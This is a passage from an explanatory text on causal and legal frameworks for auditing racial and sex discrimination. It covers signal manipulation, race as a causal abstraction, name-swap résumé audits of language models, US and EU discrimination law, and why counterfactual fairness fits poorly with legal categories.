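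Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects to replacing race with perceived race for a different reason. Earlier discrimination may have prevented an applicant from gaining qualifications, and the current employer's perception can't explain that. He interprets résumé experiments as manipulating a signal for race. The experimenter assigns names at random, so they don't depend on anyone's race, but employers don't know this and still treat them as information about race. The experiment therefore tests employers' response to race without requiring anyone to imagine changing a person's race.

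We find Weinberger's argument convincing for résumé experiments, but it doesn't extend to every audit. He focuses on cases where a decision-maker detects someone's race, and says that redlining and other uses of indirect proxies are more complicated. He also accepts that whether something counts as a signal for race depends partly on sociological and moral questions. His account supports the flipped copy much more than the counterfactual twin, which requires us to say how the applicant's whole history would have gone.

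### Race as an abstraction

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) argue that race can be a cause even if it consists of social facts. They use the example of a bird trained to peck at red objects. Nobody can make an object red without making it a particular shade, such as crimson or scarlet. We can still say that redness causes the pecking, because the bird pecks at every shade of red. They think it is a mistake to put "red" and "crimson" in the same causal graph as if one caused the other.

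They treat race as an abstraction of lower-level features in the same way. An alignment specifies which combinations of those features correspond to which race. It is causally consistent if all the possible lower-level changes that would change someone's race have the same effect on the outcome. Race then has a well-defined effect, even though nobody can change it without changing the features it consists of.

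An auditor can check this condition. In the running example, suppose that (0, −1) and (0, 1) are equally good ways of moving our applicant, who has A = 1 and X = 3, to group 0. All three models score the first row −1 and the second 1, so the alignment is not causally consistent for any of them. The effect of belonging to group 1 is 4 with the first row and 2 with the second in the blind model, 5 and 3 in the direct model, and 2 and 0 in the compensating model. With either row, the auditor can still report that belonging to group 1 raises her score in the blind and direct models.

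This check doesn't determine which features belong in the alignment. Mossé and colleagues say that choosing them takes moral judgement, and that the advantage of their framework is making the choice precise enough for others to challenge. Kasirzadeh and Smart similarly list questions for anyone who uses counterfactuals about social categories, including what the designers take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and what justifies keeping the rest of the person fixed.

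### Changing the name on a résumé

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a résumé experiment on 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and wrote four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model played a hiring manager, saw one candidate at a time, and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

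| Model | Release | Callback rate for White names minus rate for Black names, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo favored White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names by a statistically significant amount (seven after a correction for testing many models), and four showed no clear difference. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men, and most later models favored women. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how developers train models to behave well caused the reversal, but they did not test this.

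Each candidate's reference is a flipped copy in which the name is changed instead of the race field, so the name's attribution is the whole difference between the two decisions. This copy is not a counterfactual twin, because the schools and previous employers stay the same.

Differences in opposite directions cancel out in the averages. GPT-3.5-turbo chose only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The name changed the decision in 5.8 percent of pairs, although the gap is 2.1 points. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the decisions differed in 15 percent of pairs, with a gap of 3 points. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, since a model might also treat two White names differently. An auditor could test for this by swapping names within the same group.

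The result can also depend on the audit's design. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models about hiring, lending and medical triage, again changing only names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2.

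The models always tied four copies of the same application submitted under names associated with different races. But they also tied copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so we can't infer anything about race in particular from the ties. When asked what such a request was for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. When the applications varied in quality, being listed first improved a candidate's position by about 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of race or ethnicity.

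Names are also an incomplete signal. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that names carry associations with social class, which their design can't separate from race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that models respond to dialect, and that a résumé's prose can reveal an applicant's identity even after the name is removed. Swapping the name leaves those signals unchanged, so a model could pass this test and still disadvantage Black applicants whose résumés reveal their race in other ways.

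### What the law prohibits

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a practice that appears neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended it. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, an employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and a business necessity. The claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

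EU law makes a similar distinction. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favorably, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than another person is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put people of a particular origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Other directives use similar definitions for sex, religion, age and disability, but cover different areas of life.

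Plečko and Bareinboim associate disparate treatment with direct effects, disparate impact with indirect ones, and business necessity with the causal paths that an auditor permits. We can extend this comparison to the reference distributions:

| Legal category | Closest reference | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment; direct discrimination | Flipped copy | Proxies chosen because of race; features inseparable from the attribute |
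| Disparate impact; indirect discrimination, before any justification | Opposite group, averaged over one group | The law examines a particular practice, and may compare rates by their ratio |
| Business necessity; objective justification | Opposite group matched on permitted variables, or a path-specific twin | Someone must first decide what to permit, and consider alternatives |

### Where the flipped copy fails

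Courts sometimes describe disparate treatment in terms very close to changing a person's race or sex on paper. Judea Pearl supports his causal account of discrimination with a test from *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, which an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) discusses. The test is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the test for causation under Title VII as changing "one thing at a time" to see whether the outcome changes.

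Discrimination law doesn't always require the outcome to change, however. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that Title VII also prohibits an employment practice if race or sex was a motivating factor, even when other factors contributed. Suppose a model takes 5 points off a candidate's score because of her race, but she would have been rejected anyway. Changing the race in her record would raise her score by 5 points without changing the decision, so an auditor should test the score too.

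Changing a person's race on paper also fails to detect deliberate use of proxies. A bank that chooses zip codes because of the race of their residents can commit disparate treatment with a model that never receives race. The EU Court of Justice considered a similar case in *CHEZ* (2015). A woman who was not Roma herself challenged an electricity company for placing meters about six meters above the ground in a mostly Roma district, where residents couldn't easily read them. The court held that this could be direct discrimination if the company did it because of the residents' ethnic origin. Changing one resident's ethnicity would have made no difference, because the company treated everyone in the district the same way.

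Pregnancy shows why the argument about what constitutes sex matters in law. A hiring model that penalizes pregnancy but never receives sex as an input would pass a test that changes only the sex field. Congress amended Title VII in 1978 to treat pregnancy discrimination as sex discrimination. The EU Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, even if no man applied for the job. Kohler-Hausmann discusses an employer who claims to have dismissed a pregnant worker for needing physical accommodations, not for being pregnant. She argues that we can recognize this as pregnancy discrimination only if we know what pregnancy consists of and have a view about what is fair to pregnant people.

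### Gaps between groups and how to justify them

For disparate impact, the natural comparison is with the other group. US employment cases commonly use the four-fifths rule of thumb, which treats a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes a relaxed version of demographic parity that matches this rule. Shapley attributions add up to the difference between the two groups' rates, but the rule uses their ratio. A lender that accepts 90 percent of one group and 75 percent of the other passes with a ratio of 0.83, although the attributions sum to 15 percentage points. If the rates are 10 and 7 percent, the attributions sum to only 3 points, but the lender fails because the ratio is 0.7. An auditor should therefore report both rates along with the attributions.

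The breakdown by feature may still be useful, because a claimant usually has to identify the particular practice responsible for the disparity.

Business necessity is harder to translate into a calculation. Grabowicz and colleagues warn that a company could claim it for any feature that improves its predictions, and that a model with enough such features can reconstruct a protected attribute. The choice of permitted variables also affects which kind of discrimination the audit tests for. If the auditor permits every feature except race, matching on those features produces a copy of the person with only race changed, so the audit tests for disparate treatment instead of disparate impact.

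Federal enforcement of disparate-impact law has declined sharply. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to deprioritize it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations it funds. An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so workers can still sue, and some states have their own laws. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

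### Why the counterfactual twin matches none of them

The counterfactual twin doesn't closely match any of these legal categories. Weinberger observes that when we ask whether an employer discriminated against someone last week, we presumably aren't asking whether she would have got the job if she had lived her whole life as a person of another race. Her twin reflects everything that race changed before she applied, including the decisions of schools and earlier employers. Disparate-impact law covers some of those effects, but it compares groups of real people and doesn't require their differences to be effects of race.

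The compensating model, X − 2A, is counterfactually fair, but if A is race, a US lender that used it would probably be breaking the law. The model is counterfactually fair only because it gives applicants with the same X different scores depending on their group. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. But as we saw at the start, without A the lender in the running example can be counterfactually fair only by giving everyone the same score.
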